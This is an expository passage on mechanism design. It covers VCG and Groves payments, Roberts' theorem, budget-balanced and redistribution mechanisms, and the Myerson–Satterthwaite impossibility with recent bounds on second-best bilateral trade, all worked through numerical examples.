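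This is because the point at which the best choice changes determines the prices. With the others' reports fixed, Ann must face a single price for each building, since otherwise she would choose whichever report got her that building for the lowest payment. If her value for the library is 5 and her value for the park is x, the park's total is x + 2 and the library's is 14, so the park should win when x is above 12. For truth-telling to be in her interest, she must prefer the park, after payment, exactly when x is above 12, so the park must cost her 12 − 5 = 7 more than the library.

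- If it cost only 6 more and x were 11.5, the library should win, but Ann would gain 0.5 by exaggerating to get the park.
- If it cost 8 more and x were 12.5, the park should win, but Ann would gain 0.5 by understating its value to get the library.

The same reasoning fixes the other price differences. The only thing left to choose is h, a single amount added to all of Ann's prices.

This argument works only if x can be close to 12 on either side. If the designer knew that x was either 9 or 15, any price difference between 4 and 10 would work. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design with General Type Spaces* (Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm, 2025) gives an example in which such a gap between possible values helps a seller. A bidder wants either item A or item B and values the one she wants at $4 or more, but the seller doesn't know which one it is. Suppose she wants A and values it at $5,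 a second bidder values B at $3, and a third values A at $1.

The best allocation gives A to the first bidder and B to the second. VCG charges the first bidder $1 for A and would charge her $3 for B if she wanted that instead. Any Groves mechanism must keep this $2 difference. She may value B at only $4, so to ensure she never loses by taking part, a Groves mechanism can charge at most $4 for B and therefore at most $2 for A. The seller can earn more by charging her $4 for either item. She still reports honestly and still wins the item she wants, because no values lie between wanting only A and wanting only B.

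### What else a strategyproof rule can maximise

Green, Laffont and Holmström assumed that the designer wants the highest total. In 1979 Kevin Roberts asked which choices any payments at all could make strategyproof. Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, state his answer as follows. Suppose there are at least three options, each participant's value for each option can be any number, every option can win, and the rule doesn't use chance. If some payments make the rule strategyproof, there are weights k₁, ..., kₙ, none negative and not all zero, and a constant c for each option, such that the rule always chooses an option with the highest value of

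k₁v₁ + k₂v₂ + ... + kₙvₙ + c,

where v₁, ..., vₙ are the participants' values for that option.

With equal weights and no constants, this is the utilitarian rule. If Ann's weight is 2 and the others' are 1, the park beats the library by 20 to 19. Ann then pays 4, half the loss she imposes on the others, and she prefers the park at that price to the library at half a point. The constants can represent building costs. With equal weights, if the library cost 4 more than the other two buildings, its total would fall to 10 and the park would win.

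Shahar Dobzinski and Noam Nisan called the original proof of Roberts' theorem "somewhat 'magical'" and gave a new one in *A modular approach to Roberts' theorem*. Mishra and Sen's proof is easier to follow because it turns the problem into one about rankings, much as Arrow did. They begin with rules that treat all options alike.

1. A winning option keeps winning if everybody's value for it rises by more than their value for any other option. Suppose the park wins, and Ann's values change in this way first. Her prices depend only on the others' reports, so they stay the same. She liked the park at least as much as anything else at those prices and now likes it strictly more, so the rule must still choose it. The same argument then applies to Ben and to Cat.
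2. It follows, after some work, that the comparison between the park and the library depends only on people's values for those two. Changing everyone's value for the pool can make the pool win, but can't reverse the order of the other two.
3. Adding the same amount to Ann's values for both buildings doesn't change the comparison either. All that matters is the list of gains and losses that a switch from the library to the park would bring.
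4. If two such lists each justify a switch, so does their sum, since one switch can follow the other. If a list justifies a switch, so does half of it, because otherwise two halves would not add up to a justified whole. The lists that justify a switch therefore lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the equation of that boundary is a weighted sum of gains and losses set to zero.

No weight can be negative, because a switch that benefits everyone is always justified. Mishra and Sen then extend the result to rules that favour some options, and this extension adds the constants.

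The voting theorem allows only dictatorships, while Roberts's theorem allows every weighted utilitarian rule, including dictatorship, in which one person has all the weight. If a designer wants to treat all participants alike and all options alike, no strategyproof voting rule without chance does so when there are three or more options. With payments and unrestricted values, the utilitarian rule is the only strategyproof rule that does, apart from differences in how ties are broken.

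The theorem depends on its wide domain. With two options, a majority vote is strategyproof without payments but does not maximise a weighted sum of people's values. Limits on the size of those values can also allow other rules. Mishra and Sen describe one for two people and three options, A, B and C, with values between 0 and 1. In effect, C wins if the first person values it at least 0.5 more than B. Otherwise, the rule subtracts 1.5 from A's total and chooses the option with the highest total. The payments that make this strategyproof never charge the first person more than 0.5 extra for C instead of B, however much the second person loses. The rule is strategyproof only because subtracting 1.5 prevents A from winning in the cases where this cap matters.

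### What the proof takes for granted

The proof that honesty is dominant assumes private values, meaning that each participant knows what every option is worth to them and nothing the others know would change it. It also assumes that the mechanism finds the option with the highest total. If there are too many options to check and the mechanism picks one that is merely good, Ann may be able to steer it to a better one by lying. Because h must not depend on her report, the neighbourhood can't simply return the 4 points it collects to the three people who paid them. In many settings, no Groves mechanism has payments that sum to zero, according to *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016).

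The proof also requires that the extra amount someone would pay to get one option instead of another doesn't depend on how much they are already paying. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (Ma, Meir and Parkes, 2018) calls such preferences parallel and shows that the proof doesn't need utility to be strictly linear in money. Ann's preferences are not parallel if she would pay $4,000 to get a park instead of a free library, but only $2,000 extra to get the park instead of a library that costs her $3,000.

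Ma and colleagues considered mechanisms that, like VCG, don't use chance, can choose any option, never pay participants and never leave anyone worse off than if they got their least favourite option for free. If participants may have any quasi-linear preferences, plus even one kind of preference that is not parallel, the only such mechanisms that are strategyproof with three or more options are dictatorships, in which one participant picks from a list of options with fixed prices. Payments therefore offer a way around the voting theorem that works however people value the options, but depends on their preferences being parallel.

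Strategyproofness protects only against lies by one person at a time. Suppose Ben and Cat agree to report 100 for the pool and 0 for everything else. The pool wins, and neither of them pays anything, because the pool would still have won if either one had been left out. Ben gets 4 instead of 3 and Cat gets 6 instead of 3, while Ann gets nothing and the true total falls from 14 to 10. Vickrey explicitly assumed that bidders don't collude. Clarke considered side deals, but expected them to be hardly worth arranging among more than ten people and, unlike Ben and Cat's deal, to leave the choice unchanged.

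VCG can also raise very little money. Suppose a seller offers two adjoining plots of land. Ann would pay $100,000 for both together but nothing for one alone, Ben would pay $100,000 for the first, and Cat would pay $100,000 for the second. Ben and Cat win. Without Ben, the others' highest total value would be $100,000, which is what they get with him, so he pays nothing. Cat pays nothing for the same reason. The seller receives nothing for land that Ann would have bought for $100,000. The outcome still has the highest total value, but few sellers would accept it, and Prasad and colleagues report that VCG is almost never used in practice because its revenue can be so low. Dobzinski and Nisan, in *Multi-unit auctions*, point out that the best allocation can also be hard to compute, and look for strategyproof auctions that only come close to the highest total.

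## When can the payments stay within the group?

In the neighbourhood example, the VCG mechanism picks the library, which has a total value of 14, and collects 1 from Ann and 3 from Ben. If that money goes to outsiders, the three neighbours keep a net benefit of 10, less than the 11 they would have had by building the park and charging nobody. A mechanism that charges people therefore maximizes the group's welfare only if the payments also sum to zero, a property called strong budget balance.

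The neighbours can't split the 4 equally, because their reports would then affect their refunds. Suppose Ann reports 10 for the park instead of 9. The library still wins and Ann still pays 1, but Ben's payment rises from 3 to 4, because without him the park would now win with 12. Ann's refund therefore rises by a third of a point. An expert quoted in *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* suggests settling inheritances by auctioning the items among the relatives and dividing the money equally, which has the same flaw. In the piano auction, Ben could bid $89 instead of $60, still lose to Ann, and collect a third of the extra $29 she pays.

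### The condition for balance

In a Groves mechanism, each participant pays an amount h, which depends only on the others' reports, minus the others' total value for the chosen option. Each person's value therefore appears in the payments of the other n − 1 people, and all the payments together come to

h₁ + h₂ + ... + hₙ − (n − 1)W,

where W is the highest total value. The payments balance only if (n − 1)W equals a sum of n terms, each independent of one participant's report.

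Mitra (2001), in *Incomplete Information and Multiple Machine Queueing Problems*, attributes a simple test for this condition to Mark Walker. One chooses two possible reports for each participant, calculates W for every combination, and adds the results, with a plus sign if an even number of people give their second report and a minus sign if an odd number do. If W meets the condition, the sum is zero. For example, a term that doesn't depend on Ann's report has the same value for both of her reports but opposite signs, so it cancels.

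Suppose Ann and Ben are deciding whether to go ahead with a project. Each person's value for it, after paying their share of the cost, can be anything between −3 and 3. The test can use the values 2 and −1.

| Ann | Ben | W | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | + |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | − |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | − |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | + |

The sum is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2, so no Groves payments balance. Since the values fill an interval, only Groves payments make the best decision strategyproof, so balance is impossible. If 2 and −1 were the only possible values, Ann and Ben could go ahead whenever at least one of them was in favour. That rule would maximise the total without payments, and neither of them would gain by lying.

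Mitra credits the impossibility for public goods to Hurwicz, to Green and Laffont, and to Walker. *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism for Making Optimal Public Decisions* (Walker, 1980) showed that any strategyproof mechanism in a broad class of problems falls short of Pareto efficiency for almost all preferences. *On the Generic Nonoptimality of Dominant-Strategy Allocation Mechanisms* (Hurwicz and Walker, 1990) extended this to economies in which people only exchange goods they own. According to *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities* (2026), an efficient strategyproof rule can't even avoid a deficit if participants may refuse to take part and their values can be any numbers, positive or negative.

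### Problems that split into parts

The payments can balance when W is a sum of terms that each leave out at least one participant's report. The simplest case is when everyone knows that one participant has no stake in the decision. W doesn't depend on that person's report, so they can receive whatever the others pay.

Waiting lines also meet the condition. Suppose a plumber will spend an hour at each of three homes, and each hour of waiting costs Ann $30, Ben $20 and Cat $10. The best order is Ann, Ben, Cat, for a total waiting cost of $40. In every pair, the person with the lower cost waits an hour for the other, which adds $20 to the total for Ann and Ben, $10 for Ann and Cat, and $10 for Ben and Cat. None of these amounts depends on the third person's report.

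VCG charges Ann $30, because she delays both of the others by an hour, and charges Ben $10 for delaying Cat. Each person then receives a refund equal to the lower of the other two people's costs, which is $10 for Ann, $10 for Ben and $20 for Cat. The refunds add up to exactly the $40 collected, and nobody can influence their own refund. Ann therefore pays $20 overall, Ben pays nothing, and Cat gets $20 for waiting two hours.

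With only two people, there is no third person to receive the refund. De and Mitra (2019), in *Balanced implementability of sequencing rules*, proved that for linear waiting costs, balance is possible if and only if there are more than two participants. This covers jobs of different lengths if everyone knows the lengths. Each pair then contributes the smaller of its two possible waiting costs to the total. But Chun, Mitra and Mutuswami (2023), in *Balanced VCG mechanisms for sequencing problems*, found that the plumber's refunds, when adapted to such jobs, can treat identical people differently.

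Adding a second plumber can make it impossible to balance the payments. If two plumbers serve three people, only one person waits. The total cost is then the lowest of the three hourly costs, which depends on everybody's report. Mitra proved that payments can't balance if the number of servers is even, or if there are at most twice as many people as servers. In other cases, they can balance only if waiting costs have a particular form.

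Payments within the group also make it possible to choose the mean of people's favourite points, which people could manipulate without payments. If each person's loss is the square of their distance from a building, the lowest total loss is the sum of the squared distances between all pairs of people, divided by n. For favourites at 0, 0 and 1, that is (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2/3. With three or more people, there is always someone outside each pair, so the group can build at the mean with payments that balance. Theodore Groves and Martin Loeb obtained this result for quadratic preferences in 1975.

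### Balancing the budget under a prior

Payments can balance in many more settings if honesty only has to be best on average. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet published a mechanism for this in *Incentives and Incomplete Information* in 1979, as Kenneth Arrow did the same year. It pays each participant the total value that the others can expect from the decision, given that participant's report and the prior. The other participants fund this payment in equal shares. Everyone then wants to maximise the expected total value, as in a Groves mechanism, but the payments sum to zero. The mechanism requires a condition on participants' beliefs, which holds when their values are independent.

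Suppose Ann's and Ben's values for the project are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between −$3,000 and $3,000. If Ann reports r, in thousands of dollars, the project goes ahead when Ben's value is above −r, and his expected value from the decision is (9 − r²)/12. Ben pays Ann this amount, and she pays him the corresponding amount for his report. On net, the person whose report is further from zero pays the other a twelfth of the difference between the squares of the two reports.

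If Ann's true value is v, her expected gain from reporting r is v(3 + r)/6 − r²/12, plus a constant. This is highest at r = v, so honesty is best on average, but not in every case. If Ann's value is −2 and she knows that Ben will report 1, an honest report stops the project and she pays $250. She could also stop it by reporting a little less than −1, and she would pay almost nothing.

The mechanism may also leave someone worse off than staying out. If Ann's value is −$3,000, the project never goes ahead, yet she expects to pay $500. Anyone whose value is below about −$550 expects to lose compared with having no project and no payments. The right comparison, though, depends on what would happen without the mechanism. Grüner points out in *Public Goods, Participation Constraints and Democracy* that the alternative may be a majority vote with equal cost shares, which can force costs on people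 who value the project little. An efficient, balanced mechanism can sometimes make everyone at least as well off as they would be under such a vote.

### Giving up a little efficiency

A strategyproof mechanism can balance the budget by sometimes choosing a worse outcome. Green and Laffont proposed drawing one participant at random, running a VCG mechanism among the others, and giving the proceeds to the person drawn. That person can't affect the outcome and so has no reason to lie.

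In the piano auction, if Ann is drawn, Ben wins the piano and pays Ann $20, which is Cat's bid. If Ben or Cat is drawn, Ann wins. The expected value is ($60 + $90 + $90)/3 = $80, and all of it stays within the group. The ordinary second-price auction would leave the group only $30 if its proceeds went to outsiders.

With n bidders, this method gives the object to the highest bidder with probability 1 − 1/n and to the second-highest with probability 1/n. *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* studies all rules that attach a fixed probability to each place in the order of bids. Write π₁ for the highest bidder's probability, π₂ for the next one's, and so on, with no place getting more than the one above it. Balanced strategyproof payments exist exactly when

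π₁ − (n − 1)π₂ + C(n − 1, 2)π₃ − C(n − 1, 3)π₄ + ... = 0,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a.

Small chances for lower bidders have a large effect in this equation because the numbers of combinations are large. With 14 bidders, the highest can have 793 chances in 798 and the next five one chance each. The person who values the object most then gets it more than 99% of the time, compared with about 93% under Green and Laffont's method. Nobody is worse off for taking part. *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (2016) similarly concludes that the impossibility isn't too restrictive for large groups, even when people can have any values for several options.

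### Returning most of the money

Another approach always picks the best option and returns as much of the VCG revenue as possible without running a deficit. In 2006 Ruggiero Cavallo proposed giving each of the n participants 1/n of the smallest revenue the mechanism could have collected, given the others' reports. In an auction of one object, this is 1/n of the second-highest bid among the others. Ann and Ben would each get a third of $20 and Cat a third of $60, so $33.33 of the $60 revenue would return to the group.

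In 2009, Mingyu Guo and Vincent Conitzer, and independently Hervé Moulin, found the rule with the best worst-case guarantee. *Redistribution Mechanisms for Assignment of Heterogeneous Objects* (2014) explains that Guo and Conitzer maximised the share of the revenue returned, while Moulin minimised the money lost relative to the value of the best allocation. When nobody may lose by taking part, both approaches give the same rule. With four bidders for one object, each bidder's refund is two sevenths of the second-highest of the other three bids, minus one seventh of the lowest of those three.

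| Bidders for one object | Share returned at worst, Cavallo | Share returned at worst, best rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 50% | 57% |
| 6 | 67% | 84% |
| 10 | 80% | 98% |

Refunds are harder to design for a shared project than for an auction, because whether the project goes ahead depends on the sum of everyone's reports rather than only the highest bids. Guo (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision*, considers a project that a group should build if their values add up to at least its cost. With three participants, the best rule guarantees two thirds of the greatest possible welfare after payments. For large groups, the best earlier guarantee for arbitrary values was close to one half.

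Guo proved that the guarantee can approach 100% as the group grows. Ann's ideal refund depends on how far the total falls short of the cost, and therefore on her own report, so Guo's rule estimates the shortfall instead. It replaces her report with one drawn from the others and averages over the draws. It estimates the error of this estimate in the same way, then the error of that correction, and so on. A small surcharge, independent of each person's own report, covers the remaining error and prevents a deficit.

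The loss is of order 1/log log n. For a million people, log log n is only about 2.6, so the theorem shows that the loss approaches zero as n grows but guarantees little for groups of realistic size. The rule also doesn't ensure that everyone gains by taking part.

### When it is better not to charge at all

If the payments leave the group, a less accurate decision without payments may leave the group better off than the best decision with them. Sometimes the payment is pure waste, such as time spent in a queue. *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning* (Hartline and Roughgarden, 2008) studies this problem for computer systems, which often can't charge money but can delay traffic or make users perform useless calculations, as some anti-spam schemes do.

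Suppose two people want an object, and their values are equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100. In a second-price auction, the winner values it at $66.67 on average and pays $33.33, so the pair keeps $33.33. Tossing a coin gives them $50 on average. Now suppose that 100 people each have a 1% chance of valuing the object at $1,000 and otherwise don't want it. A lottery among them yields $10 on average. A second-price auction yields about $370, because there is a 37% chance that exactly one person wants the object and gets it free.

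The difference depends on how quickly high values become rare. In a strategyproof mechanism, a person's gain depends on the chance they would have of winning at each lower value. In the piano auction, Ann would win at any value between $60 and $90, so she gains $30. Raising the chance of winning at one value therefore benefits everyone with a higher value. The benefit per unit of probability is the share of people above that value divided by the density of people at it, which is the inverse of the hazard rate.

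If the hazard rate rises with value, as it does for the uniform and normal distributions, giving low-value bidders a chance of winning does the most good. A strategyproof mechanism can't favour low bidders over high ones, so the best it can do is hold a lottery with equal chances. If the hazard rate falls with value, the second-price auction is best. If it rises over some values and falls over others, the best rule can group bids into bands and pick a winner at random from the highest occupied band. With n bidders, even the best rule may keep only a share of order 1/log n of the highest possible welfare.

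Drexl and Kleiner (2015), in *Optimal Private Good Allocation*, allowed payments between participants and counted only money that left the group as a loss. They found that if hazard rates are increasing, the best deterministic strategyproof rule never takes a net payment from the group.

In *Why Voting?*, Drexl and Kleiner studied a group deciding whether to accept a proposal. They required rules to be strategyproof and deterministic, to never run a deficit, and to decide without regard to people's names. People may abstain and let the others decide. Under these conditions, the mechanism can't refund any of the payments.

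Refunds can't be negative, because someone who is indifferent to the proposal would abstain if the mechanism charged them a fixed amount. To see why they can't be positive either, suppose that for some reports by the others, Ann's refund is positive and the proposal would pass if she were neutral. If she instead reports the same value as its strongest supporter, no single person's report decides the outcome, so nobody owes a payment. Ann's refund is still positive, because it doesn't depend on her report, but the mechanism has no money to pay it. If the proposal would fail when she is neutral, the same argument works with its strongest opponent.

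A rule that responds to strength of preference must therefore lose money. Drexl and Kleiner prove that this loss outweighs the benefit of responding to strength if people's values are independent and hazard rates rise as preferences get stronger in either direction. The best rule is then a vote without payments, and the majority it requires depends, as in the earlier weighted vote, on how much each side tends to care.

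In the example with Ann, Ben and values between −$3,000 and $3,000, the best decision would give them a combined $1,000 on average if nobody had to pay. VCG leaves them with $500 after payments, while requiring both to agree gives them $750.

A mechanism that uses chance can do better than voting. With four people whose values have the same distribution, the best voting rule yields $1,125 on average. Picking one person at random, applying VCG to the other three and giving their payments to the person picked yields about $1,219.

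VCG can also beat voting when values are correlated. Suppose a proposal is equally popular in good and bad times, but on average benefits people in good times and harms them in bad times. The number of votes doesn't indicate whether times are good or bad, so no majority requirement is right for both. VCG accounts for how much people care, and in this case its total payments shrink towards zero as the group grows. In a large enough group, it therefore yields higher welfare than any vote, even if all the payments are lost.

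## Why can a buyer and a seller not always trade efficiently?

The balanced mechanism of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet always picks the best outcome, but some participants expect to lose by taking part, and in a private sale they could refuse. This creates a conflict between efficiency, a balanced budget and voluntary participation even in the simplest trade, where one person owns an object and another may want to buy it.

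In Myerson's bargaining example, the seller's value is $0 or $80 and the buyer's is $20 or $100, with equal chances. When exactly one side is eager (a seller at $0 or a buyer at $100), Myerson's revised plan lets them trade with probability only 5/6, even though the buyer values the good more than the seller does.

Suppose a seller values a good at $0 or $80 and a buyer values it at $100 or $20, with all four combinations equally likely. If a mechanism always trades when the buyer's value is higher, a seller whose value is $80 sells half the time, and he must not expect to lose by taking part. A seller whose value is $0 could report $80 and sell just as often for the same payment, while giving up something worth $80 less to him. He could therefore expect at least $40 from lying, so honesty must bring him at least $40 too. By the same reasoning, a buyer whose value is $100 must also expect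 at least $40. Each of these cases occurs half the time, so before they know their values the two must together expect at least $40. The average gain from trade is only ($100 + $20 + $20)/4 = $35, so the mechanism would need an outside subsidy averaging at least $5.

If they trade with probability q when only one side is eager, the amount they must expect falls to 40q dollars and the average gain falls to 25 + 10q dollars. These amounts are equal when q = 5/6.

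### The theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this happens in almost every trade between two people. Trade is efficient if the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does. No mechanism achieves this under the following conditions:

- Each side knows only their own value, and the two values are independent.
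- Each value can lie anywhere in some interval, with positive probability density throughout, and the two intervals overlap.
- Both sides are risk-neutral and have quasi-linear utility.
- Honest reporting is best on average, given the prior.
- Once they know their own value, neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- No money comes from outside.

By the revelation principle, the theorem covers every way of bargaining, including haggling over many rounds.

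The impossibility depends on the condition on densities. Suppose the object is worth $1 or $4 to the seller and $0 or $3 to the buyer, with equal chances. At a fixed price of $2, they trade only when the values are $1 and $3, which is the only case where the buyer values the object more. But if the seller's value has positive density everywhere from $1 to $4 and the buyer's has positive density everywhere from $0 to $3, the impossibility holds, even if some of those densities are small. The intervals must also overlap, because if every possible buyer's value is above every possible seller's value, always trading at a fixed price in between is efficient.

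### Why the VCG mechanism runs a deficit

Suppose Ben owns a piano worth $60 to him and $90 to Ann. The VCG mechanism charges Ann the loss she imposes on Ben, which is $60, and pays Ben the benefit he brings to Ann, which is $90. Both do best by reporting their values honestly, since neither can change their own price. Each gains $30, but the trade creates only $30 in total, so an outsider must provide the other $30. Whenever there is a trade, the outsider's payment equals the total gain.

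Other Groves mechanisms add a fee that does not depend on the participant's own report. Such fees could cover the deficit only if everybody was willing to pay them. If both values can lie anywhere between $0 and $100, Ann might value the piano at $0. She would then never buy it, so she would refuse any fee that was positive on average. The mechanism can't charge the fee only to people with higher values, because they would then have a reason to understate their values.

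### Why no other payments work

This argument does not settle whether a mechanism that is only Bayesian incentive compatible could do better. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that it could not, by showing that incentives determine how much each side must expect to gain.

Let Q(s) be Ben's chance of selling when he reports the value s, and U(s) his expected gain from honesty when s is true. If he reports s′ instead, he gets the money that a seller with value s′ would get, but gives up something worth s′ − s less to him. Honesty is therefore best only if

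U(s) ≥ U(s′) + (s′ − s)Q(s′).

Swapping s and s′ gives a limit in the other direction. As the two values get closer, the limits meet, so U must fall at a rate of Q(s) per dollar as s rises. Ben's expected gain at s is therefore his gain at his highest possible value plus the sum of Q over all values from s up to that value. Payments do not appear in this formula, so any two mechanisms that trade in the same cases give each side the same expected gain, up to a constant.

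F₁(t) is the probability that Ben's value is at most t, and F₂(t) is the same probability for Ann's value. A price t lies between Ben's value and a higher value of Ann's with probability F₁(t)(1 − F₂(t)). The gain from a trade is the distance between the two values, so integrating this probability over all t gives the expected gain from efficient trade. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) also derives this formula.

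The same probabilities determine what the mechanism must leave to each side. Under efficient trade, Q(t) = 1 − F₂(t), so Ben must expect at least the sum of F₁(t)(1 − F₂(t)) over his own interval. Ann must expect at least the sum over hers. Prices in both intervals count twice, although the trade creates the gain only once. The smallest subsidy that makes efficient trade possible is therefore

∫ (1 − F₂(t)) F₁(t) dt,

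taken from Ann's lowest possible value to Ben's highest. It is positive whenever the intervals overlap. If they coincide, it equals the entire expected gain, as under VCG.

### The best that can be done with uniform values

Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected gain from efficient trade, called the first-best gain, is ∫ t(1 − t) dt = 1/6. The smallest subsidy needed to achieve it is also 1/6.

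Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades must fail. If the mechanism trades at values s and b, all sellers with values below s, a share s of sellers, must gain more, since they could report s. So must all buyers with values above b, a share 1 − b of buyers, since they could report b. On average, each trade therefore brings in b − s but requires the mechanism to leave s + 1 − b to the two sides. The budget balances only if b − s averages at least 1/2 across the trades that happen. Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that this holds for any bargaining game in which either side can refuse to take part. If Ann and Ben traded whenever her value was higher than his, the average difference would be only 1/3.

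Since the gain and the effect on the budget both depend only on b − s, the best mechanism makes the trades with the largest differences. If it trades whenever the difference is at least d, the average difference is d + (1 − d)/3, which equals 1/2 when d = 1/4. Trade then happens with probability 9/32, so the expected gain is 9/32 × 1/2 = 9/64. This is the second-best gain, the highest possible under the incentive, participation and budget constraints.

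| Mechanism | They trade when | Expected gain | Share of first-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-best | b is above s | 1/6 | 100% |
| Second-best | b is at least s + 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | s is below 1/2 and b is above it | 1/8 | 75% |
| Ben names a price, Ann accepts or refuses | b is at least (1 + s)/2 | 1/8 | 75% |

A simple game studied by Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson reaches the second-best gain. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if Ann's is at least as high as Ben's, they trade at the average of the two. In one equilibrium, Ben names 2s/3 + 1/4 and Ann names 2b/3 + 1/12, so they trade exactly when b is at least s + 1/4. If the piano is worth 0.4 to Ben and 0.6 to Ann, he asks for about 0.52 and she offers about 0.48, so they don't trade.

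Ben's asking prices are spread evenly from 1/4 upwards. If Ann raises her offer p slightly, she makes a few more trades, each worth b − p to her, but she pays half the increase in every trade she would have made anyway. Her best offer is the one at which these effects cancel, so b − p = (p − 1/4)/2, which gives p = 2b/3 + 1/12.

The same game has worse equilibria. In one, Ben names 1/2 if his value is below 1/2 and 1 otherwise, while Ann names 1/2 if her value is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Neither gains by changing strategy, and the result is the same as with a fixed price of 1/2.

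### At least half of the gain

The uniform case loses 16% of the first-best gain, but some other distributions lose more. Proofs before 2026 showed only that the second-best gain in the worst case was between 31.7% and 73.6% of the first-best gain. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the second-best gain is always at least half of the first-best gain, and that no larger share holds for all distributions.

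*Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (Bei, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a second proof, which also covers markets where several buyers and sellers pair off. Both proofs penalise a budget deficit at some rate α, scoring each trading rule by its expected gain minus α times its deficit, or plus α times its surplus. For any α, the best possible score is at least the second-best gain, because the second-best mechanism has no deficit. The two are equal at the α for which the best possible score is lowest. It is therefore enough to find, for every α, a rule that scores at least half the first-best gain. Such a rule is easier to find because it may run a deficit.

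Bei and colleagues' mechanism randomly tightens the condition for efficient trade. It ranks a buyer by the share of possible buyers with higher values, and a seller by the share of possible sellers with lower values, so traders with lower ranks are keener. The mechanism then draws a factor between 0 and 1 for each side, and a pair trades only if trade would still be efficient after dividing each trader's rank by the factor for their side. With a factor of 1/2 for buyers, for example, a buyer at 10% trades only if a buyer at 20% would also have gained from trading with that seller. When one factor is high, the other is low, so the mechanism is strict with one side at a time.

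A stricter rule loses some trades, but keen traders would gain less by posing as reluctant ones, so the mechanism can leave them less money. Bei and colleagues choose the random factors so that the score is at least a certain share of the first-best gain. This share is 100% when α is 0 and falls towards 50% as α grows, without ever reaching it. As α rises, the rule goes from running a deficit to making a surplus, so at some α its budget balances. There its score equals its expected gain, which is therefore more than half of the first-best gain.

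Liu and colleagues instead build their rule by going through the buyer's possible values from lowest to highest. At each value, they allow only as much trade as needed to keep the score high enough, starting with the sellers who value the object least. Most of their proof shows that this procedure never runs out of useful trades to add.

In the distributions where the loss comes close to one half, Ann's value is usually near 0, with a long tail and a small chance of being exactly 1. Ben's is the mirror image, usually near 1 with a small chance of being exactly 0. Only a trade between the keenest possible buyer, with value 1, and the keenest possible seller, with value 0, brings in more money than the mechanism must leave to the two sides. The best mechanism uses that surplus to fund trades between one of these extreme types and a partner who is keen enough. No money is left for trades between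 an extreme type and a less keen partner, or between two people with intermediate values. In the limit, these lost trades make up half of the first-best gain.

The loss is smaller for more ordinary distributions. *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets* (Liu, Qin and Wang, 2026) showed that the guarantee rises to about 72.5% if the buyer's hazard rate rises with value, as in the uniform case. If each side has only two possible values, the guarantee is 8/9. Myerson's plan exceeds this, achieving $33.33 of a possible $35, or about 95%.

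Bei and colleagues calculate that an outside subsidy worth 1% of the first-best gain raises the guarantee from 50% to 56.6%, and one worth 10% raises it to 73.5%. Full efficiency in every case requires a subsidy equal to the entire first-best gain.

### Letting one side make an offer

The second-best mechanism depends on the details of how the buyer's and seller's values are distributed. A simpler method is to toss a coin to decide who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The designer then needs no information about the values, though whoever makes the offer needs to know how the other's value is distributed.

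*A Geometric Analysis of Gains from Trade* (Hartline and Wang, 2025) gives a short proof that this achieves at least a quarter of the first-best gain. The proof fixes Ann's value and considers the possible sellers who value the piano less than she does, whose median value is m. The gain from trade between Ann and each of these sellers is her value minus the seller's, and m divides this gain into a part above m and a part below m.

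- **Above m.** Ann could offer m. Half of these sellers would accept, and she would gain the full distance from m to her own value. No trade with her has a larger part above m, so she gets at least half of that part of the total gain.
- **Below m.** Ben could ask for the price that ranks twice as high among sellers' values as his own. If 10% of possible sellers have values below his, he asks for the price that 20% of them are below. For any price t below m, half of the sellers with values below t then ask for more than t, and Ann accepts because their asking prices are no higher than her value. Together, the sellers therefore get at least half of this part of the gain.

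Ben can follow this strategy without knowing Ann's value. He and Ann each profit at least as much from the offers they actually choose. Since each makes the offer half the time, they keep at least a quarter of the first-best gain.

Bei, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *The Power of Simple Mechanisms*, improved the guarantee by proving that random offers secure at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the gains from trade. The exact worst case is still unknown, but Shang and Chen (2026), in *An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade*, constructed distributions for which random offers achieve only 43.7%. Their construction nests scaled-down copies of a distribution inside one another, so that the losses at each scale add up.

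### Why the loss of welfare is smaller

Total welfare is the value of the object to whoever ends up with it. It includes the object's original value to the seller, which remains even if trade fails. With uniform values, Ben's value averages 1/2, so the highest possible average welfare is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. The second-best mechanism achieves 96% of that welfare, compared with 84% of the possible gain from trade.

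Liu, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Sharp Second-Best Welfare in Bilateral and Matching Markets*, proved that second-best welfare is always at least 88.8% of the highest possible, and that this bound is tight. The distributions that lose the most welfare are different from those that lose the largest share of the gain, and they lie between two extremes. When a mechanism loses nearly half of the gain, the object is usually worth almost as much to Ben as it could be to Ann, so the whole gain is tiny compared with the object's value to Ben. If the object is always worthless to Ben, he has no private information, and they can trade at a price of almost zero with practically no loss.

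McAfee drew a similar conclusion from distributions he worked out numerically. Private information destroys the largest share of the gains from trade when the seller is likely to value the object highly, which is also when those gains are small.

### Only fixed prices are strategyproof

All the guarantees so far rely on Bayesian incentive compatibility. If a mechanism must always make honesty the best choice, have Ann pay exactly what Ben receives, and never leave either of them worse off, the designer can only set a price in advance and let each accept or refuse it. Kathleen Hagerty and William Rogerson proved the main version of this result in 1987.

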